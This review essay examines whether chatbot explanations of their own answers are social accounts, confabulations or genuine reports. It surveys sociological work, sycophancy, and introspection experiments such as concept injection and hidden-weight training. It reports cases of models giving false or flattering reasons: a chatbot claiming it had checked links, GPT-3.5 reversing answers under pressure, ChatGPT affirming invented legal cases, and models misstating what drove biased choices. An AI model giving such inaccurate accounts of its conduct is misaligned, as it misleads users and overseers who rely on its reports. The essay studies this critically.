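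Garfinkel disagreed, as *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) shows from recordings and papers in his archive. He worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and told colleagues there that the program supplied "one half" of an exchange, and that one could understand what it was doing only with the other half, which came from the person. On this account, users were making sense of ELIZA's replies by the methods they used with everybody else, and were not deluded.

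Garfinkel tried to make the conversation fail so that he could see these methods more clearly. In 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, he and a student, William Korn, used a similar program called LYRIC. In one run Garfinkel typed almost nothing but hesitations. When he typed "Well" and a row of dots, LYRIC produced a message that it understood perfectly and a request for more. When he typed "Um", it produced a question about whether he had always felt that way. Eventually it displayed a statement that its opinion wasn't important and the words "MACHINE DOWN".

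Garfinkel and Korn could read LYRIC's script, so they could tell whether its "I understand perfectly" was a report of anything. Garfinkel saw this as an advantage, because knowing the machine's rules let him concentrate on what people did with its replies. A large language model has no such script to consult, so it is an open question whether its explanation describes the process behind an answer, which was never the case for ELIZA. A modern chatbot also contributes much more to the account. Erdal notes that ELIZA tended to look incompetent once users demanded that it correct a misunderstanding. GPT-3.5 met such demands with apologies and reasons, which could make it seem more competent than before.

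### Alexa's explanations

An explanation can also fail because it doesn't suit the conversation. Amazon added a feature to Alexa, its voice assistant, that lets users ask why Alexa did something. Alizadeh, Pins and Stevens (2023) reported early findings on the feature from a project with 33 German households. In a longer study, *Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues*, Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues (2024) followed its use in 19 households over 19 months. Alexa often gave a single reply that wasn't adapted to the situation. In the long run, users turned to other remedies, such as switching the device off, instead of asking it what had gone wrong.

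After trying out alternatives in role-playing workshops, Alizadeh and colleagues recommended explanations that develop over several turns and respond to the user's feelings and circumstances. This would make Alexa's explanations better accounts, but whether it would make them better reports depends on what the device draws on when it answers. A system could follow every recommendation and soothe its users without telling them anything true about the error.

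### Why training could favour acceptable reasons

GPT-3.5 could have learned to talk about when it last checked a link without anyone at OpenAI teaching it to. Customer-service emails, forum threads and apologies for broken links all contain complaints followed by reasons. A model that has learned to continue such text will tend to follow a complaint with a reason, even if it has never done what the human writers were describing. Claude's description of carrying the 1 in an addition is a similar case.

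Later training on human preferences could strengthen this habit. According to Erdal, it rewards factual accuracy as well as friendliness and helpfulness, but accuracy is easier to judge for some statements than for others. A rater can click on a link and find that it is dead, but neither the rater nor a reward model can check the chatbot's stated reason for the dead link against its computation. Developers also commonly give a chatbot hidden instructions to act as a helpful assistant, and helpful assistants usually give a reason when asked for one.

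This argument concerns what training would encourage. Testing it would require comparing a model's explanations before and after each stage of training, which neither Erdal nor Shane did. A preference for acceptable reasons also does not rule out accurate ones. If the true reason is acceptable and the model has the information it needs to state it, a rater has no cause to mark it down.

### What the view predicts

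If chatbot explanations are accounts, they should take up the terms of the question. The user who asked about "fake websites" got a confession that the websites were fake. A chatbot can also take up the user's terms while disagreeing. When a user asked GPT-4 why it had given the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix, and whether it had hallucinated, it still organised its explanation around the user's word, replying that the error was "not a hallucination".

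Explanations should also appear most often where someone treats the chatbot's conduct as a problem. The violin test and the request to leave out Nancy B.'s family both fit this, but the pattern is clearer for apologies than for reasons. When the asteroid user first corrected the number, GPT-4 apologised without giving a reason, and the user had to ask for one. In another of Erdal's conversations, a user told GPT-3.5 that a line it had quoted from the Greek writer Pausanias was not on the page it linked to. GPT-3.5 apologised, gave the same link again and quoted the missing line at greater length. In the six conversations, reasons mostly came after something stronger than a simple correction, such as a complaint, an accusation or a direct "why".

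A third prediction is that chatbots will explain acts that never took place if the user describes them as real. The radish explanation is an example. A reply that the chatbot had no record of giving advice about radishes would count against this prediction, and newer models may well reply that way more often than the one Shane tried.

If the account view is right, some explanations should still be true. When the asteroid user eventually asked where GPT-4 had found the wrong number, it answered that it had not looked the number up, that it worked from its training, and that it might have mixed up two pieces of information. The question prompted this answer and supplied some of its wording, but the answer may well be correct. Nobody traced the computation, so we don't know. Rival views also allow for some true explanations, so this prediction isn't evidence for the account view over them.

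An analyst can almost always find some way that a reply suited its occasion, much as Garfinkel's students found good advice in random answers. Erdal chose the six conversations for their analytical potential, so they can illustrate these predictions but can't show how often the predictions fail. To test the predictions properly, researchers would have to state in advance how the explanation should change and then vary the question while keeping the original answer fixed, as Pütz and Esposito did on a small scale.

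### Can a machine give an account?

Ethnomethodologists use "member" for someone who has mastered the everyday methods of a society and whom others can hold responsible for using them. Some would say that a chatbot is not a member and so can't give accounts at all. Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a 1995 critique of AI by Graham Button and colleagues, who regarded talk of machine intelligence as a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this term for errors such as seeing all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking where the university is.

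According to Reeves, what engineers call "natural language understanding" is an achievement of the people who design, program, stage and demonstrate the technology, and has little to do with language or understanding in the ordinary sense. Reeves also warns against "agentification", in which a product comes to look like a marvel that acts by itself because the people who build and maintain it are no longer visible.

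This point has some merit. If the late employee blames the train too often, her manager will stop believing her. The chatbot has no comparable stake in its excuse. ChatGPT promised to tailor its advice more closely to radishes in future, but, as Shane notes, nothing it learned in that chat would affect the next one.

However, one can call a statement an account because of what it does for the people who receive it, without deciding what produced it. The laptop user addressed the chatbot as "a robot" and "mister" in a single sentence and complained to it about its service. Erdal coined the word "socioinstrument" for something that people treat both as a faulty tool and as a party who should answer for the fault. *Breaching the Future* (2019) describes focus groups on autonomous systems for the home in which people also expected the systems' behaviour to be accountable to them. People can have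 such expectations without mistaking a machine for a person. The asteroid user, for example, wrote of "ai like you" and still wanted an explanation.

Garfinkel had a similar argument about witches with the sociologist Erving Goffman in 1964. Goffman said that witches were obviously not real and that sociologists should help correct the belief in them. Garfinkel replied, "You god damn better believe in witches, otherwise you are not doing your job!" He meant that a sociologist has to explain how people come to treat witches as real, with real consequences. Eisenmann and colleagues take the same approach to chatbots and leave open whether a machine's intelligence or agency is real. Mlynář and colleagues similarly describe AI as seeming to be both "a conceptual impossibility and a social reality".

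This answer justifies calling the explanation an account for the user, but not saying that GPT-3.5 was trying to save face, which would imply that it had a reputation to protect. The point about the people behind the product also still holds. A person who wants somebody to answer for a wrong diagnosis will have to go to the hospital or the company, even if the chatbot readily apologises.

### Is it only sycophancy?

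Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Pütz and Esposito asked GPT-3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but the chatbot said no. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologised, said that it had misspoken and said the number was prime. When they asked "Are you now sure?", it went back to its first answer. Both times it said no, it cited 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. The confession about the fake websites and the repeated "You are correct" about Nancy B. look like examples of the same tendency. If so, calling these explanations "accounts" may add only a sociological label.

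The asteroid conversation doesn't fit this explanation. The user raised the idea of hallucination three times, first as a question and then with growing confidence, and GPT-4 rejected it each time. Erdal suggests that the model didn't recognise the word as a term for AI errors, because its training text ended in September 2021, before that use became widespread. But a model that simply agreed with users would have accepted the idea whether or not it recognised the term. In another conversation, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong words to a hymn. When the user objected, it made the excuse that the hymn had many versions and the user might have a different one in mind, which conceded less than the user had asked for.

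The laptop user didn't suggest a reason for the dead links, so the chatbot had no proposed cause to agree with. Sycophancy might predict the apology, but it gives no grounds for expecting a claim about an earlier check. It also doesn't predict when a chatbot will give reasons. On the account view, whether a chatbot gives reasons should depend on whether the user has treated something as a problem, and the reasons should vary with what the user already knows. Suppose a doctor and a patient both accept a chatbot's diagnosis and ask for the reason. Neither has expressed a view for the chatbot to echo. If its explanations show recipient design, the two should still get different reasons, and both reasons might be true.

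The account view doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 changed its answer about 9791. Someone who is asked "Are you sure?" can also give a reason for keeping their answer, and that reason would be an account too. Sycophancy explains the change of answer, while the account view explains why the change came with "I misspoke". If "sycophancy" were widened to cover anything that keeps a user content, including excuses that contradict the user, it would no longer predict that the chatbot will agree.

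## The view that chatbot explanations are reports with no access to what they describe

The account view leaves open whether a chatbot's explanation also describes its computation. Other researchers think it can't, except by luck or good guessing. They see Claude's "I carried the 1" as an attempt to report a computation that Claude has no way of inspecting. Sarkar (2024) makes this case in a short workshop paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*.

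### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from what AI researchers usually mean by an explanation. Tools such as LIME and SHAP use a model's behaviour to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Sarkar calls the results "mechanismal" explanations, meaning explanations of a mechanism. He takes them as the standard and holds that an explanation of why a model produced an output has to be grounded in the process that produced it.

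Sarkar writes that when a user asks a chatbot to explain its answer, producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", and nothing in it requires the model to examine how it reached the answer. He thinks the same is true if the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. The request for an explanation may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism that produced the answer.

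A grounded explanation would refer to the training data, the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or the internal states that produced the answer. Sarkar argues that if the model can't draw on any of these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". He concludes that self-explanations are not explanations. He finds even the term "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous, because it suggests the model has reflected on its answer.

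Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because the text is exogenous to the output, or outside it. An exoplanation may be correct, and he thinks it can be useful. People mostly want to know whether an output is right and what to do if it isn't. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first display a disclaimer that it cannot do so, then give arguments for and against its answer.

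Sarkar illustrates the danger of trusting exoplanations with the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases such as Westlaw contained it. This is a poor example of a failed self-explanation, because the lawyer asked about the case, not about how ChatGPT had produced the citation. A model could inspect its own computation perfectly and still be wrong about what is in Westlaw.

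### Whether a second run lacks access

Sarkar shows that a model without access to the process behind its answer can't report on that process, but he doesn't show that models lack this access. If the same model is processing the same text, the run that produces the explanation can use internal states from the earlier turns. Whether it does is an empirical question. Similarly, a person who explains a decision an hour later is using their brain a second time, but this alone doesn't show that they have forgotten how they decided.

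The parameters are a special case, because the model uses the same ones for the explanation as for the answer. But a model can use its parameters without being able to describe them, just as most people speak their native language without being able to state its grammar.

Sarkar's standard of grounding is also stricter than the one people apply to each other. He notes that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did. "I turned left because the road was flooded" can be a true report even though it leaves out the driver's brain. Similarly, "I chose B because you told me an expert had chosen it" could be a true report of why a model gave its answer without mentioning internal states.

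*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) defines an explanation as grounded if the cause it gives matches what people observe when they intervene. Chacón Sartori applied this definition to models' explanations of outside systems, such as compilers, but it extends easily to self-explanations. If a model says it chose B because of an expert's opinion, researchers can remove the opinion and see whether the model still chooses B. A match would not be enough to make the explanation a report, because a model that always gave the expert's opinion as its reason would sometimes be right.

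Besides the argument from how models work, Sarkar cites studies in which models misstated the reasons for their answers, and one in which their explanations performed about as well as LIME's. This evidence supports his remark that exoplanations don't work "at present", but not the "cannot" in his title. His definition of an exoplanation includes the same "cannot", so nobody can apply the term to a particular explanation without first establishing whether the model had access. The proposed disclaimer has a similar problem, because the chatbot would display it even when its explanation happened to be an accurate report.

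### Doubts about faithfulness and about the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues drop the "if" in their position paper, citing Sarkar for the flat statement that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. This is one of their three reasons for calling self-explanations "questionably faithful". Another is that faithful explanation requires keeping the decision separate from the explanation, whereas asking for an explanation may change the decision. Even then, the model might explain the changed decision correctly. The third is that sycophancy, hallucination and bias can lead models to give coherent but misleading reasons. This is a good reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how common they are.

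Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticize the usual tests of faithfulness, which alter the input. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive and gives the word "delightful" as its reason. A researcher deletes "delightful" and checks whether the rating changes. But a model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and deleting a comma can change an answer, so a changed rating doesn't prove that "delightful" mattered. Models may also keep rating a review after the researcher removes every emotional word, because they fall back on what they learned in training. If the altered text is too unnatural, the model may refuse to answer.

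Researchers can reduce some of these problems by running each prompt many times and by deleting unimportant words for comparison. If the tests are unreliable, they are also unreliable as evidence against self-explanations, and "questionably faithful" would have to mean that we don't know how faithful the explanations are, not that they are mostly unfaithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability as well, or how far they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A medical chatbot could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could argue for different options. Researchers could compare how accurately and quickly people decide with and without the explanations, although the group has not run such a study.

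Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a complement to faithfulness and "not a substitute for it" because, they argue, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems right for a developer who needs to know what caused an error in order to fix it, but wrong for a doctor. If the chatbot supports a diagnosis by pointing to a blood test, the doctor can look at the test, and it doesn't matter whether the chatbot used it to reach the diagnosis. Elsewhere, they come close to agreeing when they recommend treating self-explanations as arguments whose value does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion.

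### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have access to the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and decisions. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when interviewers asked about it directly.

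Nisbett and Wilson suggested that if people can't observe why they chose something, they explain it using general theories about what causes what. In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect when they saw it afterwards, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

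Nisbett and Wilson expected such reports to be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, because the general theory would then point to it. They also acknowledged choosing situations in which they thought people would be mistaken.

The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In their critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argue that position was at most an indirect cause. Shoppers generally looked at the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up with the last pair, on the right. They would then be correct to name quality as their reason and to deny that position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one they saw on Thursday. It would be odd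 to say that the day had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

A philosophical commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review notes that this leaves unexplained why nobody described comparing the pairs in order. The commentary criticises the experiment because the stockings were identical, so participants had no good reason to prefer one pair, which makes it "a virtual invitation to confabulation". On this view, the experiment doesn't support conclusions about ordinary choices.

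Accurate reports are another problem for Nisbett and Wilson, who attributed them to general theories that happened to give the right answer. According to a summary on PhilArchive, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this argument was impossible to falsify. Sarkar's view could have the same flaw if it treats every correct self-explanation as a lucky exoplanation. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders offers a way to test such claims. If people know more about their own choices than a well-informed observer does, they must be relying on more than general theories.

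Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made this comparison with better methods. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and traffic noise, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between participants' reports and these results was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when the choices were between films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy were worse at judging how much each attribute had mattered, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

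The participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, and some still did worse than chance. But their average advantage over observers is hard to explain if people have no access at all to how they choose. According to Wikipedia's article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

None of this shows that language models have access to their computation, since brains and transformers may differ in this respect. But the method of comparing a subject's explanation with an observer's still applies. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, calls for a similar comparison when language models explain human decisions. A plausible reason should not be credited as an explanation if a narrator who knew only the choice could have produced one just as good. When a model explains itself, a second model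 that sees only the transcript can serve as the observer.

### Confabulation and account

People who hold the no-access view often call self-explanations confabulations. Psychologists first used the word for patients with memory disorders who fill the gaps with invented stories and believe them. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, extends it to ordinary people who explain a choice without access to what caused it. On this definition, a confabulation is an explanation that the speaker believes but that isn't based on the relevant evidence. It is usually false, but it could be true by accident. Since it is unclear whether a chatbot believes anything, the most one can say is that its explanation sounds sincere.

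Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who all choose the right-hand stockings and say they were the brightest. Sylvia chose them because they looked brightest to her, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose them because of their position and is confabulating. Swati also chose them because of their position, but she takes "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice rather than describe what caused it. Someone who holds the account view would look for this possibility first.

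Suppose a manager gives a chatbot the CVs of two candidates, Tim and Arya, and asks which one to interview. It picks Tim. When the manager asks why, it replies that Tim has more relevant experience. But the two have equal experience, and tests show that the chatbot picks whichever candidate is listed second. Both views accept these facts.

People who call the reply a confabulation think the chatbot tried to report why it had picked Tim and failed because it had no access to how the order affected its choice. On this view, the remedy would be to give it that access or to train it to admit that it doesn't know.

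On the account view, the right kind of answer depends on why the manager asked. If she has to defend the choice to a colleague, she needs a good reason for preferring Tim, and the reply doesn't give her one because its reason applies equally to Arya. A better answer would have been that nothing in the CVs separates the two candidates. The chatbot could have found this out by rereading the CVs, with no access to its own computation. If she asked because she suspected that the order had made a difference, she wanted a report, and the reply was a false one even on the account view.

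Now suppose that Tim does have more experience, but the chatbot would still have picked Arya if her CV had come second. The manager who has to defend the choice now has a sound argument, but the reply misleads the manager who suspects an order effect as badly as before. It is a good justification for the choice, but it is still a confabulation if the chatbot offered it as the cause.

Defenders of the account view can't excuse every false explanation by saying that the user only wanted a justification. Sarkar is right that people tend to take "I picked him because of his experience" as a statement about how the chatbot chose. A manager who takes it that way may well let the chatbot sort the next hundred CVs, expecting it to pick the most experienced candidates.

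## The view that self-explanations carry information about the computation

The manager with the two CVs can check the chatbot's explanation by using it to make a prediction. If the chatbot picked Tim for his experience, it should pick Arya when she has more, whichever CV comes second. People who hold the third view think explanations pass such checks often enough to show that they carry information about how the model decides. They accept that many explanations are incomplete and some are wrong.

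### Predicting a model from its explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In an older test, researchers plant a misleading hint and look for it in the explanation, but recent models often ignore such hints, which leaves nothing to detect.

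The researchers used seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who leave a company, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every question had two possible answers. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, answer that he did not have heart disease, and explain why. The researchers then asked the model separately about another patient who differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five models served as observers. Each saw both patients' descriptions and the model's answer about the first, and predicted its answer about the second, once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of cases.

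The measure is called normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that observers got wrong without the explanations, so NSG is the net fraction of those errors that the explanations remove. If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, NSG is 10/30, or 33%. A negative value means that observers predicted less accurately with the explanations than without them.

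Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models. The average NSG over the models was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. An NSG of 100% was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Even so, an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for observers given its explanations.

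Some explanations led all five observers to make a wrong prediction. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with most of the larger models between 6% and 9%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and it followed a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

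That example, which looks like a hidden bias, was not typical. Misleading explanations were more likely when two patients or employees differed in certain features, and these were usually relevant to the task, such as education in a question about income. Changing sex or race had little effect in these comparisons. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features.

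### A model's own explanation and another model's

An explanation can help an observer make predictions without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. If a doctor says that chest pain during exercise worries her, we can better predict what other doctors will say too. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

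The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Qwen 3 models, NSG was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the substitutes, so the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The headline figure of up to 36.5% is mostly evidence that explanations describe criteria many models share. Only the small remaining advantage suggests that a model has information about itself that other models lack.

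That advantage has several possible sources. Most of the models could draw on their own reasoning traces when explaining an answer. The Gemma 3 models, which write no traces, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five. In some trials the model explained its answer before giving it, so the explanation may have helped produce the answer. Mayne and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned facts about itself during training and could state them without inspecting its computation.

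### Reporting hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made it impossible to explain a choice by common sense. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom shopped for one kind of thing. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and picked the option with the higher score:

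score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each w is the weight on an attribute, and each a is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. The models were given 50 choices by each character but not the weights. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations that contained no choices, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Before training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

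A correlation of 0.5 means that the stated weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real ones. The people who chose between homes to rent did better, but they were describing choices they had just made. Still, even the models' modest accuracy must have come from something that training had put into them, because neither common sense nor a transcript could have supplied it.

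It is less clear how the models produce these descriptions. When someone asks about Macbeth, the model may draw on whatever makes it choose low ceilings. Or training may have separately taught the model to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes. In that case, changing what drives the choices would not change the description, so the description would not be a report. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. The experiment also concerns lasting preferences, and a model that can state these may still be unable to say why it just gave a particular answer.

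### Placing an idea inside a model

Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude's addition, tested whether a statement depends on an internal state by changing the state. The method, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is called concept injection. To inject "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's internal state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for a range of other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for bread. Lindsey then added it to the model's state in one layer while Claude was working on something else:

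new state = old state + strength × concept vector

Lindsey told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, Claude had to say that it did, name the concept, and notice the thought before the word appeared in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models tested never falsely claimed to detect one. Opus usually missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

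The successful replies meet the three criteria for introspection that ruled out Claude's explanation of its addition. Lindsey adds a fourth, metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register that it is having the thought. If someone stimulated Claude's neurons for "love" and asked what it was thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word had become likely. Answering whether it notices an injected thought takes a further step. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

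Even a successful reply may include details that are not reports of the computation. After an injection of "constellations", Claude named the concept correctly and described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". The experiment verified that Claude detected the injection and named the concept, but Lindsey warns that further details like these may be embellishments.

### What an outsider could work out

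Siyuan Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's correct statements about itself show introspection only if it has privileged access, meaning it can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same visible evidence could not. Their main example was temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. An earlier study had found that a model could tell its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues repeated the test with different styles of sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature when asked for a factual one. Another model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well.

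Other comparisons with outsiders have had mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' judgments did. But Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues object that a model could predict its answer by working it out, without knowing why it would give that answer. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

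Concept injection passes the outsider test by design, because an injection leaves the text unchanged. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this is not enough. Every task a model performs, including judging whether a film review is positive, uses its internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. They require evidence that the model represents its own states as such. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my state" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so Claude could have succeeded by detecting only that something was unusual.

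Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they injected nothing. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, reproduced Claude's pattern on the original task but also classed many of the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell manipulated text from an injection.

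Singh and colleagues do not conclude that these models can't introspect, and they could not run the test on Claude. A person can be right about feeling dizzy without knowing whether wine or an infection is the cause. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise argues that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. But sensing that something is odd doesn't reveal what influenced a choice, which is what someone needs to know when they ask why a chatbot chose Tim.

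Some internal facts may also be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The fully trained 32-billion-parameter model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier reading the model's internal state at the end of the prompt reached 98.3% very early in training, when the model was still guessing. Even before any training, the classifier reached 37.2%, against 11% by chance. A strong disturbance leaves traces all over the network, so a model that can locate one may be unable to find the subtler causes of an ordinary decision.

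### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, the Qwen model detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it did not name the right concept in more than 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. A model with a vague impression of the concept should have made related mistakes, such as "sea" for "ocean".

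Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the model detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at the later layers. They suggest that models detect a disturbance and then guess the concept, and that a guess is correct because the injection makes the model more likely to say the word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who explained their choice of stockings without knowing what had caused it.

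*Latent Introspection* offers evidence against this. The researchers injected a concept while a smaller Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before the question. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its preferences from a late layer. Under the best prompt, these preferences picked out "programming" almost every time and "death" and "truth" more than 85% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". They carried 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which concept had been injected.

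So information about the content of an injection can survive in the model. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may only have made the right word more likely, without the model recognising anything. Both results are evidence against the claim that models lack any access to their internal states, but neither shows that a model can describe those states in detail.

### Two replies from October 2026

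Song and colleagues had shown that accurate statements can come from public evidence, and Plunkett's experiment left open whether choices and descriptions had a common source inside the model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for that source. They repeated the training with hidden weights on Qwen3-32B and saved copies of the model along the way. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the characters' weights at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything.

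Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character and chose equally well, but only one described its choices accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to describing, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the same parts contributed to both tasks in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

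This is the best evidence so far that some self-descriptions depend on what drives the choices. It holds for groups of models but not for each model, because the two ranges overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose descriptions are right but come from something other than what drives its choices.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies that possibility directly. A causal bypass occurs when a statement about an internal state relies on something that only correlates with the state. For example, someone asked to report a thermometer's reading might look at people's coats instead. Their reports would be fairly accurate on most days, but wouldn't change if someone warmed the thermometer with a match.

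Tang and colleagues trained small models to state the activity of a single neuron as it processed a given word. After training on correct examples, the models did well on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running to test whether the answers depended on it. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activity from the text, so their answers mostly did not follow the new value, except for neurons in early layers at words close to the question.

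The remedy was to overwrite the value during training as well and reward the model for stating the new one. Models trained this way followed the changes far better and were at least as accurate on undisturbed text, with the largest gains on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill did not generalize to neurons or layers they had not trained on. Tang and colleagues count a model as faithful only if it passes both tests, because a model that follows the overwritten values but misstates the natural ones is only detecting anomalies. This requirement answers the worry that Singh and colleagues raised about injection.

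### Training for faithful explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied one-word explanations. They deleted each word of a text in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. They then trained the model to name the word whose deletion lowered its confidence most, which might be "hate" in "I hate waking up early".

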